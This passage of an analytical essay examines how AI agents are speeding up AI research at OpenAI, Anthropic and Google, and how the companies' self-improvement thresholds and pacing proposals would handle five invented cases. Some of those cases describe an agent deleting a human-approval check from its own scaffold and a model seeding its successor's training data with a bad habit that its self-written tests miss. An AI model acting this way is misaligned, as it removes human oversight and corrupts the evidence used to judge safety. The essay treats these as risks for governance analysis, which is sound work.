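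OpenAI counts time instead. In mid-August, it counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure Fortune (2026) also reported, so agents worked 76 percent of all the hours. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents still worked fewer hours than people in June. This is a very fast rise, but an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, because an agent might do a day's work in ten minutes or spend all night on something useless.

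OpenAI also publishes what its researchers' use of agents would cost at the prices outside customers pay. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth a day. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000, so agents may have changed some researchers' work far more than others'. Neither figure measures how much useful research resulted.

OpenAI's definition of its "automated research intern" covers well-defined, human-directed tasks of up to a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that this is much less than a few months. A months-long research project usually involves many decisions about what to do next, and an agent could meet OpenAI's definition without making any of them.

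Google DeepMind's account is less precise. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a major factor in the company's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here means AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. This broad definition includes research that staff still take part in. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own and said people would continue to oversee it.

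AI agents already control part of the compute that Google DeepMind uses to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). This could be an important change, because companies have mostly had people decide how to divide up compute. But the agents have much less influence if "control" means using a fixed allowance for their own tests than if it means deciding which project gets the chips.

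Kavukcuoglu also credits RSI with a faster launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November. But the number of releases is a poor measure of progress. The models make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they could be variations on much the same research rather than successive advances.

### How productive the researchers are

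In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa, who works at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research output.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model, their output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. If they produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

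The estimated increase in research output depends little on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, so they must have become about 23 times as fast at it to produce eight times as much code. Their research output would then rise 2.75-fold. If code is a good replacement, researchers would spend most of their time coding and be only about five times as fast at it, and their output would rise 2.9-fold.

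The value of the code matters more. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote more lines of code per task when they could use AI, about 1.83 times as many by Kwa's rough central estimate. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. That increase only about doubles research output in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents have made researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

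Under Greenblatt's formula, the 2.8-fold increase in output makes research 1.77 times as fast. If larger training runs supply half of normal progress, eight times as much code might therefore make AI progress as a whole about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's main calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026, and their median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by four. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for details that would help readers judge this figure, including the exact question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

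People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. The open-source developers in METR's early-2025 experiment took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) cites this gap of 40 percentage points as a reason to be cautious about surveys, though it still considers them useful alongside other evidence.

AI tools have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in the first experiment did, but its newer data are only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when they ran several agents at once.

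### Whether AI can choose the experiments

Most of these figures concern work that someone has already specified. Senior researchers also choose which experiments to run, and this skill matters most when compute is scarce. For example, if agents learned as much from 40 experiments as people do from 100, a company could do 2.5 times as much research on the same chips.

Models do worse than people on at least one test of such judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, measuring how often they preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement among people.

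*TASTE* rewards agreement with experts, who could be wrong. But companies must often choose between proposals before any results exist, and *TASTE* closely resembles that situation.

Agents can sometimes make up for weaker judgement by trying many more things. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which agents worked on a research task for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They recovered 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. The researchers probably worked about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' time. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of skill, but a company can buy another 800 agent-hours more easily than it can hire ten times as many researchers.

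### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Several METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time posts, worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, although Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they lacked unrestricted access to those models and to Anthropic's systems.

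METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR compared how quickly its scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress in one year |
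|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× | 24 |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3× to 3× | 16 to 36 |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) | 23 |
| Index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× | 13 to 35 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4× | 17 |

Even the lowest figure is above 1, so METR has fairly good evidence of some acceleration on these tasks, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes strong models harder to tell apart, and success on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to less structured work.

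Mowshowitz observes that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with little change in the rate of progress otherwise. The scores of unreleased models make the continuing acceleration much clearer, and an outside observer without them could easily have missed it.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

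Research accelerated without full automation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". This fits the research-team view well, since a company's research can speed up greatly while people still do some of its most important work. It gives little support to the view that a single system improves itself.

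### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

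METR's list of redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. This information would help show whether the acceleration can sustain itself. In GovAI's model, for example, that depends on whether *r*, the return on research effort, is above 1, and nobody can estimate *r* for Anthropic from the benchmark scores alone. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

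They also have to trust METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team was offered a job at Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving its models' abilities.

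### Working backwards from the pace

If AI progress has really doubled, researchers' productivity must have far more than doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

For overall progress to double while training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra therefore puts the current increase at about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelvefold.

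This is four times Kwa's estimate for the second quarter. Some of the difference could reflect real gains between spring and October, but the methods also differ. Kwa starts from the amount of code and assumes that AI helps with nothing else, while Cotra starts from a doubling of progress and works back to the labour needed to produce it.

Cotra's result depends heavily on the pace of progress having doubled. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers' models, and compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve 1.8 times as fast. By Cotra's method, this takes 1.8², or about 3.2, times the labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This estimate is much closer to Kwa's. Until researchers can measure productivity directly, neither calculation is a good check on the other.

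### What the companies gain from their figures

Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it reports how fast its research is progressing. A company that wants to sell shares benefits if investors think its research is accelerating. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that call. But Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which gives the company a reason to report acceleration just below that threshold.

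Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of what the second pressure could produce. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but "roughly 2" would have told readers more. Anthropic did think, though, that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

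Gear Live points out that OpenAI chose its research intern goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced that it had succeeded. The result could still be correct, but an outside group could not easily repeat the test, and the numbers OpenAI published alongside it mostly measure how much its staff use agents. Kavukcuoglu's statement is even weaker evidence because it comes from the head of a company explaining the success of products the company has just released.

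Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices and monitor measures such as its share of automated research. But detailed accounts of such work are still treated as unusual. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, a TIME article of 14 October, Perrigo (2026) calls a new report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI "a rare look" at the subject.

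### Whether anyone measures the industry

The companies' figures and METR's main estimate each describe a single developer. Most evidence about the whole field concerns the abilities of its best models. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. This progress is rapid, but it would be accelerating only if each doubling took less time than the last.

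Epoch AI tested for acceleration in the field by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and comparing how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one in 2024, and several competitors had their own within months. The acceleration fits the industry view, in which a useful idea spreads and everyone's models improve, but it did not require AI to do the research.

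METR's figure of 1.4 for models from all developers is the closest thing to a recent industry estimate, but METR calculated it as a variation on its Anthropic estimate. The gap between 1.4 and 1.9 doesn't establish that Anthropic is accelerating faster than its competitors. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies fit their models more closely to benchmarks.

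To measure the industry better, companies would first need to use the same definitions. Anthropic's 26 percent cannot be compared with OpenAI's 76 percent because the first measures work done with little supervision and the second measures hours. Each company would also have to report when it first used a model internally, since release dates don't show how long its researchers had the model before outsiders did.

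The source of improvements is the hardest thing to measure. Suppose five companies each make their algorithms three times as efficient in a year. If every company made all its own discoveries, each could continue at that pace alone. If each contributed a fifth of the improvement and copied the rest, a company that lost access to the others' ideas would improve only about 1.25-fold a year. The companies' benchmark scores would look the same in both cases.

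To tell single-model self-improvement from industry-wide automation, companies could record the origin of each method used in a large training run, such as their own staff, their own agents, a published paper, a supplier, a new employee or a competitor's released model. They could give these records to an independent body that traced methods between companies without publishing how the methods work. Universities and small firms that build research agents would have to take part too, or their contributions would appear only as gains at the large developers that adopted them.

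## What each description catches and what it misses

Applying the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to particular events makes their differences clearer. The five cases below are invented, and the verdicts follow the wording in force in early December 2026. OpenAI's wording may change soon, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its framework.

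| Case | OpenAI, AI Self-improvement | Anthropic, Automated R&D | Google, ML R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants make every researcher 30 percent more productive | High only if earlier gains also count | No | Probably not |
| An outside agent rewrites its own scaffold | No | No, with one odd exception | No |
| Six companies speed up and copy one another | High probably, Critical no | Arguably yes | Acceleration level possibly |
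| A company buys chips, and models run the extra experiments | High probably, Critical no | Probably not | Acceleration level probably |
| A model writes its successor's training data and tests | No | No, but a separate row applies | No, but a separate level may apply |

### Assistants that help everyone a little

Suppose a company gives all its researchers AI assistants and each of them gets 30 percent more done. No assistant works alone.

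That last fact doesn't matter for OpenAI's High threshold, which requires an effect equal to giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. OpenAI measures that effect from 2024, so gains from earlier models count too. An engineer who did half as much useful work as the researcher would raise output by 50 percent. The newest model's 30 percent looks too small on its own, but if earlier models had already raised output by 40 percent, the total would be 1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82 times the 2024 level, and the newest model would probably reach High.

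Neither of Anthropic's tests is close to being met. People still do the research, and by the rough formula Kwa cites, 30 percent more labour makes research about 16 percent faster. If larger training runs supply half of normal progress, overall AI progress speeds up by about 8 percent. Google requires only a "substantial" acceleration, but 8 percent would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

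A description can reasonably miss this case once, but not five times in a row, because five such gains multiply output by 3.7 and make AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's would catch the combined gain because it always compares with 2024. Google's compares progress with "historical rates" without naming the years, so if the comparison period moved forward at each review, every step would look small.

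Anthropic's baseline could also drift if the company judged AI's contribution to the first 8 percent insignificant and the faster pace lasted long enough to count as normal.

### An agent outside the large developers

A small firm runs an agent on a commercial model. The agent rewrites its own scaffold, keeps the changes that help, and uses the better version to make the next change.

This is the clearest example of self-improvement among the five cases. It fits OpenAI's definition of its category, which includes a system's ability to increase its own capability. But OpenAI's thresholds concern OpenAI's researchers, fully automated research, or the pace of new model generations, and one firm's scaffold affects none of these. Google's automation level concerns teams at Google, and its acceleration level requires AI progress to speed up.

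Anthropic's replacement test is the exception. It covers what Anthropic's models "would be able to" do, and the wording doesn't limit them to Anthropic's own scaffolds. If the agent ran on Claude, and its new scaffold let Claude do all the work of Anthropic's research staff, Anthropic would have met its threshold without knowing it.

Google is somewhat more likely to notice, because it also draws on what it learns from monitoring models after release. Its assumption that nobody else will put much more effort into ML R&D helps less here, since a small group could find a better scaffold by luck or by trying something Google's researchers had dismissed.

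Scaffolds often also contain safety checks, such as a rule that a person must approve certain commands. An agent with permission to edit all of its code might delete that rule because tasks finish sooner without it. OpenAI studies such behaviour in its "Undermining Safeguards" research category. If a model shows this behaviour and is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires its own safeguards to withstand it. That requirement doesn't cover a check that the small firm wrote.

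The Institute for Security and Technology set up its initiative on recursive self-improvement partly because there is no agreement on which signals of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. The configuration seems a better unit for this case than the model, since the same weights can be harmless in one scaffold and worrying in another.

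How much the gap matters depends on how much such agents can improve. In the published experiments they made useful gains, but nobody has shown that the gains keep accelerating while the underlying model stays the same, so a single unnoticed agent is probably tolerable. Thousands of agents that shared their best scaffolds would be more worrying, and even a legal regime might overlook them. Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers without burdening smaller developers with unnecessary paperwork.

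### Six companies that copy one another

Suppose six companies use agents in their research, and each company's own agents make its progress 40 percent faster. The companies also read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's released models. Each company now gets new methods from each of the other five that add 12 percent of its old pace, beyond what it already gained by copying them. Its pace is then 1.4 + 5 × 0.12 = 2 times the old one. The whole field moves twice as fast, but a company that examines only its own agents will account for just 40 percent of its increase.

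OpenAI would probably have a model at High. By the same rough formula as before, progress that is 40 percent faster implies researchers who are almost three times as productive, a larger gain than one assistant per researcher could provide. But OpenAI would classify the model the same way, and require the same security, if the other five companies didn't exist. The model would not reach Critical, which requires one of OpenAI's own models to cause a fivefold speed-up.

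Google's verdict depends on whether it counts the full doubling or only the 40 percent that came from using its own model, and on whether 40 percent is "substantial".

Anthropic's wording fits best, perhaps by accident. The policy doesn't specify whose automation must cause the doubling, so methods that rivals' agents discovered could count. But an analyst could also classify copied methods as "general productivity", which the policy excludes as a cause. Anthropic has no good way to settle this, because it can't see how its rivals found their methods.

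Even if its verdict were correct, Anthropic would have little power over the outcome. If it stopped its research completely, each of the other five companies would still move at 1.4 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.88 times the old pace.

Someone with information from all six companies could at least measure the total. Google aims to inform government authorities when a model at one of its critical levels poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But no single model stands out in this case, so six companies with the same rule might all have nothing to report.

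### More chips, and models to use them

Suppose a company buys many more chips, its models run the extra experiments, and its pace of progress doubles. Whether automation caused this depends on what would have happened without it. In this example, the chips alone would have raised the pace by 20 percent, because the staff couldn't have run many more experiments. The models alone would have raised it by 10 percent, because they would have had few chips to experiment on, while the two together raise it by 100 percent.

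The company would lose 80 of those 100 points without the models and 90 without the chips. Each is necessary for most of the gain, so any division of the credit into two shares that add up to 100 percent is arbitrary.

Anthropic's policy contrasts automation with compute as though an analyst could separate their effects. On these numbers, automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, so the company would meet that part of the test. It would probably not meet the requirement that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, because repeating the gain would take another large chip purchase. That judgement would change if the faster research soon produced models that did more with the same chips.

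Google's framework has no exclusion for compute. The company used a model to accelerate AI development, and progress is now well above its historical rate, so the framework's acceleration level probably applies. Running experiments is also part of an engineer's job, so OpenAI's High threshold is probably met if the model's help reaches the whole research staff.

Anthropic has good reason to exclude speed-ups from extra chips, because buying a faster pace once doesn't start a self-reinforcing process. But the exclusion makes less sense for another danger, which is that people lose track of the research. If the same number of staff receive twice as many results, each result gets half as much attention, whatever caused the speed-up.

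### A model that writes its successor's data and tests

In the last case, a model writes its successor's training examples and the tests the successor has to pass. People could have done this work in the same time, so the pace of progress stays the same.

Suppose the model writes a million training examples, and 1,000 of them nudge the successor towards an unwanted habit. The tests don't check for that habit, because the same model wrote them. A reviewer who reads 2,000 random examples has an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones, but this helps only if the fault is visible in a single example. If each one looks harmless and the habit comes from the pattern across all of them, the reviewer could read several and notice nothing.

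OpenAI's and Anthropic's research thresholds don't apply, since the model neither replaces the research staff nor speeds anything up. Google's automation level might apply if the company had a team that only wrote such data and tests, and if replacing any one team were enough to reach the level, though that isn't the most natural reading.

Anthropic's row on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings fits much better. Anthropic mentions manipulation of "the evidence used to assess their safety" as well as the training of successors, so the row covers both the tests and the training data. The row applies only if the company relies heavily on the model, gives it extensive access to sensitive assets, and has reason to think it is moderately capable of acting on its own and of subterfuge, so a simple program that filled in templates for training examples would not qualify.

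For systems that do qualify, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. At first the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, a developer would add code review, limits on the model's access, monitoring, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive. Anthropic itself commits to describing the models' abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in its risk reports.

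Under automated R&D, Anthropic plans to search its development records for training data that is inconsistent with the public constitution that shapes its models. This is one of the most useful safeguards here too, but it is in a different row. A company that copied Anthropic's policy and applied each row's safeguards only when a model met that row's threshold would therefore not have to do the search in this case.

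Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level applies to any model that can evade basic oversight, even one that only answers customers' questions. It would not apply to a less able model, even one that wrote all of its successor's tests. Google considers a model's job later, in periodic risk assessments that have to account for "high-risk" internal uses. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

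Two of OpenAI's research categories come close to covering a model that writes a weak test for another model, but neither clearly includes it. "Sandbagging" covers a model that performs differently in tests of itself than in real conditions, and "Undermining Safeguards" covers a model that acts against the safeguards placed on it. OpenAI could interpret these categories broadly. If it did, the extra requirements for undermining safeguards would apply to its current leading models now, because those models are already High in cybersecurity and biology.

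### What each name leads people to look for

Someone checking for "self-improvement" will look for systems that act alone or shape their successors, so they would investigate the outside agent and the model that writes its successor's tests. They might consider assistants that help everyone a little, or six companies that copy one another, irrelevant because no system in those cases does anything to itself.

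Someone who looks for the automation of "AI R&D" will ask how fast progress is and how much of a company's work AI does. Those questions reveal the assistants, the chip purchase and at least part of the shared speed-up, but not the successor's training data if the pace hasn't changed, or anything that happens outside the company.

OpenAI's category is named "AI Self-improvement", which suggests a single model improving itself, but its criteria are about the automation of AI research. Its High level could apply to the assistants, the copying companies and the chip purchase. Neither of the category's levels applies to the two cases that best fit its name.

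Defenders of the term "self-improvement" can reply that it identifies what makes this technology unusual. Unlike an ordinary tool, a model that builds its successor can pass its faults on to it. Anthropic argues that if systems can fully build their successors, it becomes much more important to secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour. These concerns don't depend on speed, so the successor's training data is a problem even if AI research gets no faster.

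They can also deny that the term hides gradual change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes RSI as a "broad spectrum" in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The spectrum runs from using models to write code that filters data, which AI companies have done for years, to models building their successors, generation after generation, with no human intervention or understanding.

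Under such a wide definition, every large developer has been doing RSI for years, so the term no longer helps anyone decide when to act. OpenAI uses the term more narrowly in a policy statement, describing agents that do several days' worth of a researcher's work as "not recursive self-improvement". Elsewhere, though, OpenAI has called its use of agents "progress toward RSI". Amodei would put the same agents somewhere on the spectrum. A law that restricted RSI without defining it could apply to all of this work or to none of it.

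The best defence of "AI R&D" is that companies can measure it, at least roughly. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a model has influenced its successor.

Its defenders can add that a framework needs more than one threshold. If a separate row covers misaligned systems, the research threshold doesn't have to catch the successor's training data. This argument works for Anthropic, and for Google if the model is capable enough, but less well for OpenAI, whose research categories have no High or Critical levels.

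A developer can fairly say that it controls only its own models, so the three policies can't set a threshold for the whole industry. Another body would have to set one. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the short run, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this with companies that volunteer.

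### A wait between one model and the next

The choice of description also affects what people propose to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent "full" RSI.

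The speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model with significantly greater abilities, a company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

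The rule restricts only one step in a company's research, when a new model starts work on the next one. It doesn't limit how many agents the company runs, how much compute they use, or what older models do. Suppose the next model takes 60 days to build with the newest model's help, and the older model works half as fast. During a 60-day wait, the older model does 30 days' worth of that work. The newest model then needs another 30 days to finish, so the next model arrives after 90 days instead of 60. If the older model works 80% as fast, the delay is only 12 days.

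Every generation has to wait, so the delays add up. The rule also becomes more restrictive as research speeds up. If the newest model could do the work in 20 days, the older model would finish it in 40, before the wait is over. The wait would then double the time to the next model, and the newest model would not be used to make it. This tightening supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod better than the total delay does.

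Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and used its model to estimate the total. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
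| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
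| Pre-training run six weeks late, with research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are the middle of very wide ranges. The figure for the longer wait is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks the last figure in the table is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" before critical abilities arrive. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. They say the delay is so short because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August, when other models took over most of the computing power that Astra had been using.

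Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. On Häggström's optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before the dangerous point, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less dismissive and sees some value in practising the technique.

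Such a rule also has to specify which models it covers, because a company could otherwise release a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The developer would send an auditor a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

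In that design, continuing to train a version's own weights doesn't count as using it. According to the post, if the wait also blocked training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up unused until the wait ended. But this exemption might let a single system keep improving by training itself during the wait, depending on whether an auditor counted the examples it wrote for itself as internal use.

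Amodei's wait would do little about most of the five cases. The assistants would get their next upgrade two or three months late. The outside agent could keep rewriting its scaffold, since it runs on a model already on sale and isn't building a frontier model. The company with new chips could run its extra experiments with an older model. The six companies would all have to wait if the law covered them, but they could still copy one another.

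The wait gives testers two or three months to find a fault in a model before it writes any training data for its successor. But the wait may not apply to writing safety tests. The rule is about making future models more capable, and a company could argue that safety tests don't do that, so the new model might start writing them on its first day.

Two of Amodei's other principles suit that case better. One would require companies to assess risks, including misalignment, whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, regardless of the pace of progress. The other would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the safeguards worked as the company described and ask who wrote the successor's tests.

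Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Liability doesn't depend on a capability threshold, so it could reach the small firm with the self-rewriting agent, though only after harm had occurred. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient, and doubts Amodei's broader belief that careful practice can make the risks very small.

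Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI R&D. A cap restrains the whole research organisation, regardless of which model does the work or how new it is. It would directly limit the company that bought chips to run more experiments, but it would not stop the writing of the successor's training data, which takes little compute.

### Pacing the whole frontier

A cap or a wait in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about progress across all of those companies. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta.

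The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need the option to buy time. They think competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Pacing the frontier is the only remedy discussed here that is aimed at the six companies that copy one another. It would restrain the frontier as a whole, so it wouldn't matter whose agents had caused the speed-up. But the statement doesn't call for a slowdown yet or specify what the tools would be. Pacing would also do little about two of the other cases. The agent that rewrites its scaffold isn't at the frontier, and models could still write their successors' tests in a slower industry.

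Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, objects to relying on such a slow route. Jurkovic expects AI to accelerate research dramatically in 2027 and thinks that, in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. The most promising targets for lobbying would then be the companies themselves and the government of California. The US government would be worth lobbying only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, one of the signatories, also wants companies to start designing such mechanisms before the US government gets involved.

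Lifland agrees that other countries are needed, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large.

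A forum post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), argues against stopping for a different reason. Recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, and investors who are scared off may not return, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. If so, development couldn't simply resume once the safety work was done. The argument is weaker against a short wait that leaves companies free to keep training and selling models. It matters more for the tools that the July statement requests, because a government that could slow all frontier development would need to know how much it could do so before investors withdrew.
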